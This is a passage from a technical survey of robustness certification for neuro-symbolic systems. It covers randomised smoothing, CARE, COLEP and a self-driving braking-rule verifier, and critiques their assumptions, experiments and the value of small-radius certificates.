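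Unlike the sampling method of Marzari and colleagues, smoothing covers every point in the ball if the estimate of p is correct. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed system, so the deployed system must also average over noisy copies of each image, which takes many runs of the network.

### Why exact checking is as hard as counting

Finding the exact range of the final answer is hard even when the range of every network's output is known. Yang and colleagues prove that certifying a Markov logic network is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding only whether a solution exists.

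One adjustable weight is enough to show the idea. Take a formula over n yes-or-no concepts that is true in M of the 2^n possible worlds, and give the statement "the formula is true" a weight of β. Its probability is then

e^β / (e^β + t), where t = (2^n − M) / M.

As β grows, this probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at β = ln t and almost flat far from it. Suppose a program can decide whether a small, fixed change to β could move the probability by more than some threshold. With a suitable threshold, it returns "yes" only when β lies in an interval centred on ln t. We can find this interval by testing evenly spaced values of β, then narrow down its two ends. Their midpoint is ln t, which gives M. (If M is 0 or 2^n, no such interval exists, and evaluating the formula in any one world distinguishes the two cases.) The number of times we must run the program grows only polynomially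 with n, so a fast robustness checker would also give a fast way to count solutions.

Yang and colleagues therefore look for a bound instead of the exact range. They assume that a program can compute Z1 and Z2 for any set of network outputs, which is also a demanding assumption because Z1 and Z2 are both sums over all possible worlds.

### Carrying the ranges through the rules

The second stage must find the lowest value of Z1 / Z2 over all outputs that the first stage allows. Suppose a photograph shows a cat, the "cat" network stays at 0.8, and an attack can move the "animal" network's output q anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. With the same rule as before, Z1 = 0.8 + 15.2q and Z2 = 4.8 + 15.2q. The probability of "cat" is lowest at q = 0.5, where it is 8.4 / 12.4 = 0.68.

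A verifier that bounds the two totals separately would divide the smallest Z1, 8.4, by the largest Z2, 18.5, and get 0.45, which is too low to certify "cat". It would be using q = 0.5 in one total and q = 0.9 in the other, even though q must have the same value in both. Interval bounds introduce the same kind of error inside a network.

The remedy is to multiply both totals by the same factor before bounding them. The factor cancels at each value of q, so the ratio stays the same. Let the factor be exp(λ × (q − 0.5)), where the verifier chooses λ. With λ = −1.3, the factor falls from 1 at q = 0.5 to 0.59 at q = 0.9. The adjusted Z1 is then 8.4 at one end and 8.6 at the other, and never below 8.4 in between. The adjusted Z2 falls from 12.4 to 11.0. Dividing the smallest adjusted Z1 by the largest adjusted Z2 now gives the exact lower bound on the ratio, 8.4 / 12.4 = 0.68.

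For several networks, let ε_i be the change in the output of network i. In logarithms, the bound is

ln(Z1 / Z2) ≥ min(ln Z1 + Σ λ_i × ε_i) − max(ln Z2 + Σ λ_i × ε_i),

where the minimum and the maximum may occur at different changes. Swapping "min" and "max" gives an upper bound. The numbers λ_i are Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for linking two optimisation problems that share variables. As with the slopes in CROWN, every choice gives a valid bound. Yang and colleagues search for good values on a grid or at random, and consider only multipliers for which each worst case lies at an end of a network's range.

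The paper also covers tree-structured Bayesian networks, which compute the probability of an answer from conditional probabilities. One lemma in this part wrongly treats a stationary point inside the allowed ranges, where the function is flat in every direction, as a minimum or maximum. When the function is bilinear, meaning linear in each of two inputs while the other stays fixed, such a point is a saddle, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others.

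For example, let a and b be the probabilities of two independent concepts. The probability that exactly one of them is true is a + b − 2ab. If a and b both range from 0.4 to 0.6, this probability is 0.50 at the stationary point, a = b = 0.5. It is 0.52 at the corner a = 0.4, b = 0.6 and 0.48 at the corner a = b = 0.4, so the maximum and minimum both lie at corners. A verifier that used 0.50 as the maximum would produce false certificates, and checking the corners avoids this. The mistake does not affect the bound for Markov logic networks.

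### Road signs and stock news

The most detailed results are for German road signs. The system had 25 outputs, 12 for sign classes and 13 for attributes such as an octagonal border. Rules specified which attributes each sign has and which attributes cannot occur together. The baseline is a smoothed classifier without rules. Each table cell gives certified accuracy without rules, then with them.

| Noise level σ | L2 radius 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
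|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% / 96.0% | 87.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 24.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.6% / 93.4% | 88.4% / 91.0% | 71.6% / 74.0% | 0.0% / 49.2% |
| 0.50 | 84.0% / 89.3% | 80.2% / 85.4% | 73.2% / 75.5% | 61.7% / 62.5% |

The largest gains are in the cells where the baseline scores zero, but any single network would score zero there with this sample size. Even if a network detects the right class in all of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the 99.9 per cent lower confidence bound on p is only 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of that number is 3.8, so no image can have a certified radius above 3.8σ. This limit is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25, just below the radii at which the baseline fails. The rules can certify larger radii because they combine evidence from many networks, but a developer without rules could also raise the limit by adding more noise. If each method uses its best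 noise level, the advantage of the rules is 5.2 percentage points at a radius of 0.12, 2.6 at 0.25, 2.3 at 0.50 and 0.8 at 1.00.

These radii are small when the change is spread over the whole image. On a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, an L2 change of 0.25 is then about 1/255 per value. Certification took 5.39 seconds per image.

The stock-news task used 4,810 articles about nine companies, published between 2006 and 2013. Three language networks extracted a company's share price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. The rules required these to agree, so the prices on two consecutive days had to match the reported change. Yang and colleagues had no good way to certify a network against small changes to a text, so they assumed a maximum change in the networks' outputs. The experiment therefore tests only the reasoning stage.

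| Assumed maximum change in the outputs | Certified accuracy without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | 38.4% | 58.8% |

The baseline figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts an answer as certified only if the lower bound on its probability exceeds 0.5. If an attack can lower any probability by 0.5, that bound can never exceed 0.5, yet the baseline scores 94.7 per cent. The table may instead compare the correct answer with the most probable wrong answer. The researchers also plot the margin between the two, which the rules increased on many examples, but the percentages are not comparable with those for images.

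### One altered image reaches every network

On PrimateNet, the rules again raised certified accuracy overall. Yang and colleagues reported the results by the share of networks under attack. When only some networks are attacked, the calculation lets their outputs vary within their ranges and keeps the others fixed. But with half of the networks attacked, a system that used only one type of rule often did worse than one with no rules. This may be because a rule such as "a cat is an animal" can lower the probability of "cat" but never raise it, so an attack on the "animal" network can also lower the probability of a correct "cat" prediction.

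The assumption that some networks are unaffected by the attack is hard to justify when they all process the same photograph. On Chen and Zhao's traffic signs, even an attack on a single attribute disturbed the others. A certificate for 20 per cent of the networks therefore covers only those images in the ball on which the other 80 per cent give exactly the same outputs as before, and nobody can check this in advance. The assumption would be reasonable if the networks used separate sensors, such as a camera and a microphone, and the attacker could reach only one.

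Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption in a test on Word50, a collection of word images, where they allowed an attack on every network. The certificate is then valid for the whole ball, but the bound can be too pessimistic because the first stage finds the worst change for each network separately and the second stage assumes that all these worst cases happen at once.

Suppose two smoothed networks each give a concept a probability of 0.9, with C = σ = 0.25 as before. Separate bounds allow each probability to fall to 0.61, so the probability that both concepts are true can fall to 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37. But if the most harmful changes for the two networks are at right angles, an attacker has to divide the L2 budget between them. An even split lowers each probability only to 0.72, and the probability of both is then at least 0.51. The separate bounds therefore fail to certify the system even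 though it is robust, and this gap can grow with more networks.

### CARE: smoothing the whole pipeline

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, avoided both problems by treating the networks and the rules as a single classifier. Their method adds noise to the image, runs the whole pipeline on it and records the final answer. After many repetitions, the system gives the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p_A over the noise and the next most frequent has p_B, no change smaller than

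R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in the L2 norm can alter the result. For p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, R is 0.32. The noise reaches every network, so the certificate needs no assumption about which ones the attacker can affect. It also needs no separate bound for the reasoning.

Exact Markov logic calculations with many rules would be far too slow to repeat for every noisy copy, so CARE trains a graph convolutional network to approximate them. This network represents statements such as "panda" and "furry" as nodes and the rules between them as connections, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of connections. A poor approximation may reduce accuracy, but it can't produce a false certificate, because smoothing certifies the function the program actually computes.

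The following examples, which the paper highlights, compare CARE with the best earlier method at one radius per task.

| Task | Allowed change | Certified accuracy, earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with attributes (AwA2) | L2 radius 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Words (Word50) | L2 radius 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German road signs | L2 radius 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Malicious PDF files | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

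For the animals, the rules came from lists of each species' attributes and from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. The gain is largest on Word50, probably because the rules spell out the known words. As with RNPC's ten permitted digit strings, a few correct letters may identify the whole word. The gain is only 1.1 points on road signs, where the baseline was already strong.

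Zhang and colleagues report that adding more networks without rules does not achieve similar results, so the gain does not come from ensemble size alone. But if the extra networks all predict the final class, the comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the additional attribute labels that CARE's networks learn from.

### COLEP: certifying a set of answers

When a system cannot guarantee a single answer, conformal prediction may still let it guarantee a short list. The developer runs the system on a separate set of labelled images and sets a score threshold that, say, 90 per cent of the correct answers pass. For a new image, the prediction set contains every answer that passes the threshold. If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the coverage, or share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, is at least 90 per cent. An attack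 breaks this condition because the altered images no longer resemble the labelled ones.

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) extended the guarantee to attacked images for systems with rules. Its certificate again works in separate stages. Randomised smoothing first bounds each network's output, a formula then converts these bounds into a range for each answer, and the final stage uses the worst values in those ranges to set the threshold. The resulting sets are larger but keep their 90 per cent coverage within the perturbation radius. Alternatively, the developer can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate the certified coverage, the lowest level to which coverage could fall.

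Probabilistic circuits do the reasoning, so the calculation is exact, unlike CARE's approximation. The rules again have weights. In the paper's example, an attack makes a network read a speed-limit sign as a stop sign with probability 0.9, while a second network correctly gives "octagonal" a probability of 0. The rule "stop signs are octagonal", with weight w, changes the first probability to

0.9 / (0.1 × e^w + 0.9).

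In the experiments every rule had a weight of 1.5, which would lower the probability only to 0.67. This rule alone would need a weight above 2.2 to bring the probability below one half. A larger weight would also do more damage whenever an attack fooled the octagon network instead.

Kang and colleagues tested COLEP with 28 rules on German road signs, 30 on CIFAR-10 and 187 on AwA2, at L2 radii of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Its certified coverage was higher than that of RSCP, an earlier method that uses smoothing without rules, and the advantage was large at a radius of 0.5. They also attacked the complete pipeline with projected gradient descent at a radius of 0.25. Ordinary conformal prediction's coverage fell below 90 per cent, while COLEP's stayed above it, with smaller prediction sets than RSCP's. Set size matters because a set that lists every class always contains the correct one but doesn't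 help identify it.

The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions and with high probability, COLEP has higher coverage than its main network alone. The proven advantage depends on the concept networks' performance on attacked images, which an attacker would try to reduce. The certificate also takes the rules as given, and no robustness certificate would reveal a mistake in them. For example, one of the paper's shape rules for German signs is that speed-limit signs are square, but in Germany they are round.

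Coverage is also an average over images, so it guarantees less than local robustness. A system with 90 per cent certified coverage may omit the correct answer for one attacked image in ten, and the certificate does not identify which images those are.

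## A braking rule for a self-driving car: one proof through network and logic

Randomised smoothing can certify networks and rules together, but it has to run the system many times on noisy copies of each image. Manginas and colleagues bound the whole system in a single pass, without noise, using the same tools that verify ordinary networks. Their running example is a self-driving car with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. An object detector gives the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front. An action selector gives probabilities for braking and accelerating. Two rules connect these four concepts:

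- If there is a red light or a car in front, the car brakes.
- The car accelerates exactly when it does not brake.

The system outputs the probability that both rules hold. The rules only check whether the car's action fits the detector's output; they don't choose the action.

### Adding up the worlds that obey the rules

Four yes-or-no concepts have 16 possible worlds. Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of those in which a formula is true. If p(v) is the probability of concept v, the general definition is

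The weighted model count (WMC) of a formula is a sum over all worlds in which the formula is true. Each world's term is the product of p(v) for every concept v that is true in that world and 1 − p(v) for every concept that is false.

Suppose the networks give braking a probability of 0.7, accelerating 0.3, a red light 0.6 and a car in front 0.8. Five worlds obey both rules.

| World | Probability |
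|---|---|
| Brake, red light, car in front | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336 |
| Brake, red light, no car | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.084 |
| Brake, no red light, car in front | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224 |
| Brake, no red light, no car | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.056 |
| Accelerate, no red light, no car | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| Total | 0.724 |

The general definition, taken literally, gives a different total because it also multiplies each braking world by 1 − 0.3, for "does not accelerate", and the accelerating world by 1 − 0.7, for "does not brake". The total becomes 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.024 × 0.3 = 0.497. This calculation treats braking and accelerating as independent events, so the car does both with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and neither with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Either outcome breaks the second rule.

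The right figure here is 0.724, because the action selector ends in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The softmax describes one choice between two actions, so "does not accelerate" is the same event as "brakes" and should not count twice. In the formula, "does not accelerate" and "does not brake" therefore get a weight of 1. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust only if the rules' probability stays above 0.5, so the double-counted figure, 0.497, would fail even on the unaltered image. The detector instead ends in a sigmoid, which turns each score into a probability separately. A red light and a car can both be present, and multiplying their probabilities assumes that they are independent given the image.

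### Compiling the rules into a circuit

Knowledge compilation, which DeepProbLog also uses, avoids listing every world. It rewrites the formula once, in advance, as a circuit of ANDs and ORs that gives the weighted count quickly for any probabilities. To compute the count, each AND becomes a multiplication, each OR becomes an addition, and "not v" becomes 1 − p(v).

The replacement works only if the parts joined by an AND share no concepts and the parts joined by an OR are never true together. "Red light or car in front" violates the condition on ORs, and adding the two probabilities would give 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A compiler can rewrite it as "red light, or no red light and a car in front", which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Manginas and colleagues compile their rules into a sentential decision diagram, a type of circuit that always meets both conditions. After simplification, the two rules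 become

p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car),

where each word stands for the probability of that concept. The example gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724, as before. Compiling complicated rules can take very long, but it happens only once, while the system needs a new probability for every image.

Since accelerate = 1 − brake, the same quantity can also be written as

p = 1 − accelerate × h,

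where h is the probability of a red light or a car in front, here 0.92. The rules fail only if the car accelerates when it has a reason to brake, which has probability 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.276.

### From ranges for the concepts to a range for the rules

Now suppose an attacker can change the image within some radius, and a verifier has bounded the four outputs. Braking lies between 0.6 and 0.8, accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the circuit one operation at a time:

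- 1 − red lies in [0.3, 0.5] and 1 − car in [0.1, 0.3].
- Their product lies in [0.03, 0.15].
- Multiplying by accelerate gives [0.006, 0.06].
- Adding brake gives [0.606, 0.86].

The lower bound is above 0.5, so both rules hold with sufficient probability throughout the ball, and the image is robust in the sense that Manginas and colleagues use.

The range is slightly too wide because its lower end combines a braking probability of 0.6 with an accelerating probability of 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. If accelerate is always 1 − brake, the lowest value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.612 and the highest is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.83. Interval arithmetic on the formula 1 − accelerate × h, with h between 0.85 and 0.97, gives exactly this range because each concept occurs only once. Different ways of writing the circuit can therefore give tighter or looser bounds, even though they all give the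 same probability for a single image.

Even [0.612, 0.83] may be wider than the range an attacker can reach, because there may be no single image in the ball that produces the worst value of every concept at once.

### One graph from pixels to rules

Manginas and colleagues build both networks and the circuit that encodes the rules as one module in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and export it to ONNX, the standard file format for neural network verifiers. In the exported graph, the image enters both networks, their outputs form a list of four numbers, and a few additions, subtractions and multiplications turn the list into one probability. The verifier handles these operations as additional layers, so the user doesn't have to bound the networks first and the rules afterwards.

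The tool they used, auto_LiRPA, then calculates the range of possible values after every operation, starting from the pixels. Suppose the action selector's final score is between 1.2 and 1.6 for braking and between 0.2 and 0.8 for accelerating. The softmax gives braking its lowest probability when the braking score is 1.2 and the accelerating score is 0.8, which is 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − 1.2)) = 0.60. Its highest probability, with scores of 1.6 and 0.2, is 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 − 1.6)) = 0.80. These are the limits for braking in the example above, and the tool then carries them through the circuit's operations.

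The single graph makes verification convenient, but it doesn't tighten the bounds under interval bound propagation. That method computes a range for every value in the graph, including the four concepts, so it gives the same result as bounding the networks and then the circuit with intervals. A method such as CROWN, which expresses bounds in terms of the input pixels, could get tighter bounds from the single graph because it could partly account for the same image change affecting both networks. Manginas and colleagues suggest tighter methods of this general kind for future work.

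### Three thousand dashcam frames

For their test on real images, they used dashcam videos from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 22 videos of about eight minutes each. People had labelled the road users and traffic lights in the videos with 41 types, actions and locations. *ROAD-R* added 243 logical requirements, such as that a traffic light cannot be both red and green. It includes only requirements that every label in the data satisfied, so it leaves out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians don't always do so.

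Manginas and colleagues instead started from their two rules and kept only frames that fit them. In some, the car was moving forward, with no red light and no stopped car in front. In the others, it had stopped, and there was a red light or a stopped car. They took one frame every two seconds and got 3,143 images. Videos of this length would give roughly 5,300 frames at that rate, so the selection probably removed about two in five. It excluded frames in which the car had stopped for another reason, such as a pedestrian, or drove past a red light that applied to another lane.

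The labels also differ from the wording of the rules. They record whether the car had stopped or was moving forward, while the rules are about braking and accelerating, and a car moving at constant speed does neither.

Each network had four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and two ordinary layers. The input was a colour image of 240 by 320 pixels, or 230,400 values. After conventional training on four fifths of the frames, the detector was 97.2 per cent accurate on the rest and the action selector 96.3 per cent. If the researchers split the frames at random, many test images will have had a near-copy in the training set, such as a frame taken two seconds earlier at the same red light, so accuracy on unfamiliar roads could be lower.

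The table shows the share of test images for which the lower bound on the rules' probability stayed above 0.5. The number of grey levels is calculated assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, where one level of an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

| Radius (L-infinity) | Radius in grey levels | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.6% |
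| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.0% |

Verification took about 0.09 seconds per image at every radius, because interval bound propagation performs the same operations whether the ranges are narrow or wide. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 628 images, so checking them all at one radius took about a minute. Very few verifiers could process images of this size so quickly.

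On some of the roughly 20 images without a proof at the smallest radius, the networks may have broken the rules even before any change to the image. The detector and the action selector each err on about 3 or 4 per cent of images, so a few such cases would be normal.

### Less than one grey level

Even the largest radius in the table is about a quarter of a grey level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so changing a single colour value in one pixel by one level produces an image outside every ball in the experiment. If the radii were on a scale from 0 to 255, they would be smaller still.

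Brightness can change by a fraction of a level inside the system. If a program shrinks each frame by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, brightening one pixel in a block by one level raises the average by 1/16 of a level, or 0.00025. A proof at radius 0.0005 would then cover one-level changes to two pixels in every block, but only 6.2 per cent of the test images have such a proof.

The fall to zero may reflect loose bounds rather than fragile networks. Interval bounds are very loose on conventionally trained networks because the ranges widen at every layer, and the researchers ran no attack on the driving system. The share of robust images at radius 0.001 could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly all. Running projected gradient descent on the same images would have given an upper bound on that share. In the verification competition, the researchers certified about two thirds of CIFAR-10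 images at 2/255, roughly eight times the radius at which no proof succeeded here. But those images had 1/75 as many values, and the networks were trained for certification. Manginas and colleagues expect such training to substantially increase the radii they can verify.

### A car that always brakes

A more basic problem, which a better verifier and a larger radius would not fix, is that a car can satisfy the rules by always braking. The rules' probability is brake + accelerate × (1 − red) × (1 − car). The second term is never negative, so the rules are always at least as probable as braking. A car that brakes on every image, including those of motorways, would therefore have a rule probability of 1 and a certificate at any radius.

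A car whose detector never reports anything would also satisfy the rule. If red and car are both zero, the formula becomes brake + accelerate, which is 1. An "if … then" rule holds whenever its condition is false, which logicians call vacuous truth.

Networks can learn to satisfy an if-then rule by predicting that its condition is false. Takemura and Inoue describe a digit classifier that gets no labelled examples of a 6 and must learn the digit from the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". The network can satisfy the rule by never answering "9" for an upside-down image, but then it never learns to recognise a 6. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* calls this tendency "implication bias". In that 2022 paper's case study, a network that had predicted colours correctly stopped predicting "blue" after training on a rule that linked blue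 to circles. This happened because most training examples were neither blue nor circular, and each pushed the network slightly towards predicting that the rule's condition was false.

The rule score in that study is 1 − x + xy, where x is the probability of the condition and y that of the conclusion. With h as x and the braking probability as y, this is the formula for the braking rules. On an empty road where h and the braking probability are both 0.1, lowering h by 0.01 raises the rules' probability by 0.009, while raising the braking probability by the same amount raises it by only 0.001. Training on the rule alone would therefore mainly teach the detector to report fewer hazards.

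Manginas and colleagues trained their two networks on labels, not on the rules, and both were accurate, so their certificates do not come from a car that always brakes. But networks that are accurate on the original images can still fail together elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a frame shows a red light, and the networks assign probabilities of 0.95 to a red light, 0.05 to a car in front and 0.95 to braking. The rules then hold with probability 0.95. Now suppose a small change to the image lowers the probabilities of both the red light and braking to 0.05. The car drives through the red light, but because the detector misses the light, the rules still hold with probability 0.91, which is consistent with a certificate that this probability stays above 0.5.

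The threshold of 0.5 is another problem. If h is 0.97 and accelerating has a probability of 0.51, the probability that the rules hold is 1 − 0.51 × 0.97 = 0.505, so the image counts as safe. But a car that takes its most probable action would accelerate towards a hazard to which its own detector assigns a probability of 0.97.

Both gaps close if the verifier uses the human label. For a frame that people have labelled with a red light, it can prove that the braking probability stays above 0.5 throughout the ball, as long as the ball is small enough for the light to remain visible. But this is ordinary local robustness of the action selector, and proving it requires neither the detector nor the logic. The rules add much more to a proof when they compute the answer, as in digit addition, than when they only compare two networks that the same attack can fool.

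The experiments with *ROAD-R* show that a model can obey every rule and still often be wrong. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested six detection models, and more than 90 per cent of their predictions broke at least one of the 243 requirements. The researchers then trained the models on the requirements and corrected the outputs so that every prediction obeyed them all. The best resulting model scored 31.8 out of 100 for finding and labelling road users, against 30.8 for the same model without requirements.

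These corrected models are an example of what *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls verification by design, in which the developer builds a requirement into the system instead of checking it after training. The developer could easily build in a braking rule by making the car brake whenever the detector reports a hazard. The rule would then need no proof, and safety would depend entirely on the detector.

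### Fog, stickers and wrong rules

Many dangers to a real car change the image by far more than these radii. For example, thin fog that mixes 10 per cent white into a picture raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, which is a hundred times the largest radius in the experiment. A sticker on a traffic sign can turn white pixels black, a change of 1.

Sticker attacks have worked well against research models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether they also work on commercial cars. They used patterns computed on public models to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four vehicle models, all from the best-selling brands in the United States. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers,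 although the attack succeeded every time against some functions of some cars.

One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars store the type and location of a recognised sign until they have passed it, so an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car could recognise it. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 at each of ten independent moments, it succeeds at all ten with probability 0.9^10 = 0.35. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. Even with a probability of 0.1 at each of the ten moments, such an attack works with probability 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent succeeded at most 6.6 per cent of the time, even when the attacker knew the whole model.

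Robustness on single frames is therefore an unreliable guide to how the car behaves. The car may rarely miss a sign even if its network has no robustness certificates. But if the car keeps every false detection in memory, its network may need to make almost none.

The rules can also be wrong. "If there is a car in front, brake" would stop a car from ever following traffic, and the experiment avoided this only because its labels referred to stopped cars. A red light may apply to another lane. Neither rule mentions pedestrians, so a car that accelerates towards one on an otherwise empty road obeys both. A network that learns only from the car's actions may also learn the wrong meaning for a concept, so that its "red light" output responds to pedestrians too. Manginas and colleagues reduced this last risk by training the detector on separate labels for red lights and cars.

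A braking rule is hard to specify without using the detector. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that most verification tools cannot handle "stop in front of a stop sign" because they need a property written in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. Nobody can list the pixel values that make up a stop sign. In their specification language, one network's output can describe the condition for another, so a recognition network determines whether there is a stop sign. Such a proof covers only the signs that the recognition network detects.

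### Are small balls worth certifying?

Some researchers object to the whole approach of proving robustness within a small distance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the one-step gradient attack, argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In one of their examples, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The streamer needs to preserve the content but has no reason to make the changes invisible, because viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. In the braking example, someone who wants the car to miss a red light could simply cover the lamp.

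Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that a certificate doesn't show that an answer is right, and that even an image an attacker has already altered can have one. Their example of an empty guarantee is again a constant classifier, which has a certificate for every input. They warn that users who hear of "guaranteed" robustness may neglect other precautions, and that today's certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Attackers who see the certificates can also use them to rule out places to search.

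Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended the practice in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They regard robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement for critical uses, not as a complete definition of safety. Unlike the set of all images that look the same to a person, a small ball can be defined exactly. If another network judged which images look the same, an attacker could fool both networks at once. The braking rules have the same weakness, since one network judges whether the other should brake.

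They also point out that the ball can be defined by something other than pixel changes, such as the angle of a rotation. The verifier limits the angle and adds the rotation to the network as an extra step. Fog could be handled similarly. If t is the share of grey mixed into the picture, a verifier could try to prove that the car brakes for every t from 0 to 0.3. A proof would cover changes far larger than any in the dashcam experiment, but only for evenly spread fog, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

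The two sides disagree less about altered images than it seems. Mangal and colleagues propose checking each image when the system receives it and withholding an answer if no certificate exists. If an attacker changed the image by at most epsilon, the original is within epsilon of the altered version, so a certificate for the altered version at that radius proves that the original would have received the same answer. An adversarial example can therefore have such a certificate only if the attacker changed the image by more than epsilon. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who stay within this limit but object that real attackers may exceed it.

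The critics currently have the better case on the braking system. The certified radii are smaller than the smallest change an image file can store, so the certificates don't yet meet a useful minimum. The constant classifier is also a more serious problem here than for ordinary image classifiers. Certified accuracy exposes it, but the share of images that obey the braking rules doesn't, because a car that always brakes scores 100 per cent. These faults come from this particular property and from loose bounds, so they don't show that a larger certified radius for a better property would be worthless. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is mainly useful as part of training, but it was not used that way in the driving experiment.

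They also cite work on systems that steer by camera, in which more accurate perception led to stronger safety proofs for the whole system. Networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at the points where they were locally robust. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that certificates could be used as one part of a larger argument.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof about a network helps only if someone connects it to the requirements of the whole vehicle and to stated assumptions about its surroundings. For fog, developers could measure how often the detector misses a red light at each level of visibility, then analyse the car's behaviour given those error rates. The detector should also be able to report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful reading as a fact.

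They recommend a monitor that watches the learned controller while the car drives and hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something looks unsafe. The braking verifier takes 0.09 seconds per image on the researchers' server, or about 11 frames a second, which is nearly fast enough for this role. It would detect the car accelerating while the car's own detector reports a red light, but not if the detector had missed the light. The simpler controller also needs a safe action to take, and braking hard is not always safe when other cars follow closely.

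## Sums of handwritten digits: the cost of exact proof and the loss from bounds

The braking rules compile into a circuit with only a few operations, so the networks caused almost all the looseness in that proof. When Manginas and colleagues replaced interval arithmetic with exact calculation only in the circuit, the results on the dashcam frames barely changed. Digit addition tests the reasoning step better because each extra digit enlarges the circuit while the network stays the same.

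### Why the extremes lie at corners

Suppose a verifier has found a range for each of n concept probabilities. Together the ranges form a box, and the verifier needs the lowest and highest probability of the answer anywhere in it. A compiled circuit never multiplies a concept by itself, because the parts joined by an AND share no concepts. Its polynomial can therefore contain xy but not x². If every probability except x stays fixed, the answer's probability is a straight line in x,

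p = A + B × x,

where A and B depend on the other probabilities. A straight line over an interval has its lowest value at one end. From any point in the box, we can move x to whichever end does not raise p, then do the same with y, and so on. After n moves every probability is at an end of its range, and p is no higher than at the start. Some corner of the box therefore has the lowest value, and by the same argument some corner has the highest.

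This reduces an infinite search to 2^n corners. Each digit has ten probabilities, so two digits give 2^20 corners (about a million) and five digits give 2^50 (about 10^15). A good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. Many corners are also impossible outputs, since the ten probabilities for a digit must add up to 1 and cannot all be at their lower ends. The extremes over the box are still valid bounds but may be wider than necessary.

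### Where intervals lose

Interval bound propagation avoids the search, at a price that the rule "exactly one of x and y is true" illustrates. Its probability is

p = x(1 − y) + y(1 − x).

Let x lie in [0.8, 0.9] and y in [0.1, 0.2]. At the four corners, x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) equals 0.74, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.74, so its true range is [0.68, 0.82]. Interval arithmetic puts x(1 − y) in [0.64, 0.81] and y(1 − x) in [0.01, 0.04], which add up to [0.65, 0.85]. The lower end of that range uses x = 0.8 in the first product and x = 0.9 in the second.

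Each variable appears twice in the formula, and the interval bounds are loose because raising x increases one product and decreases the other. Repetition alone does not cause this loss. In xy + xz, x also appears twice, but raising any probability raises every term that contains it, so the minimum has all three at their lower ends and interval arithmetic finds it exactly. Rewriting the original formula as ½ − 2(x − ½)(y − ½) removes the loss, since each variable then occurs once and interval arithmetic gives exactly [0.68, 0.82], but many rules have no such form.

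The loss from bounds can grow as the circuit gets larger. Suppose the rule requires an odd number of concepts to be true, and the circuit processes the concepts one at a time. The probability of x is in [0.8, 0.9], and the probability of each other concept is in [0.1, 0.2].

| Concepts | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
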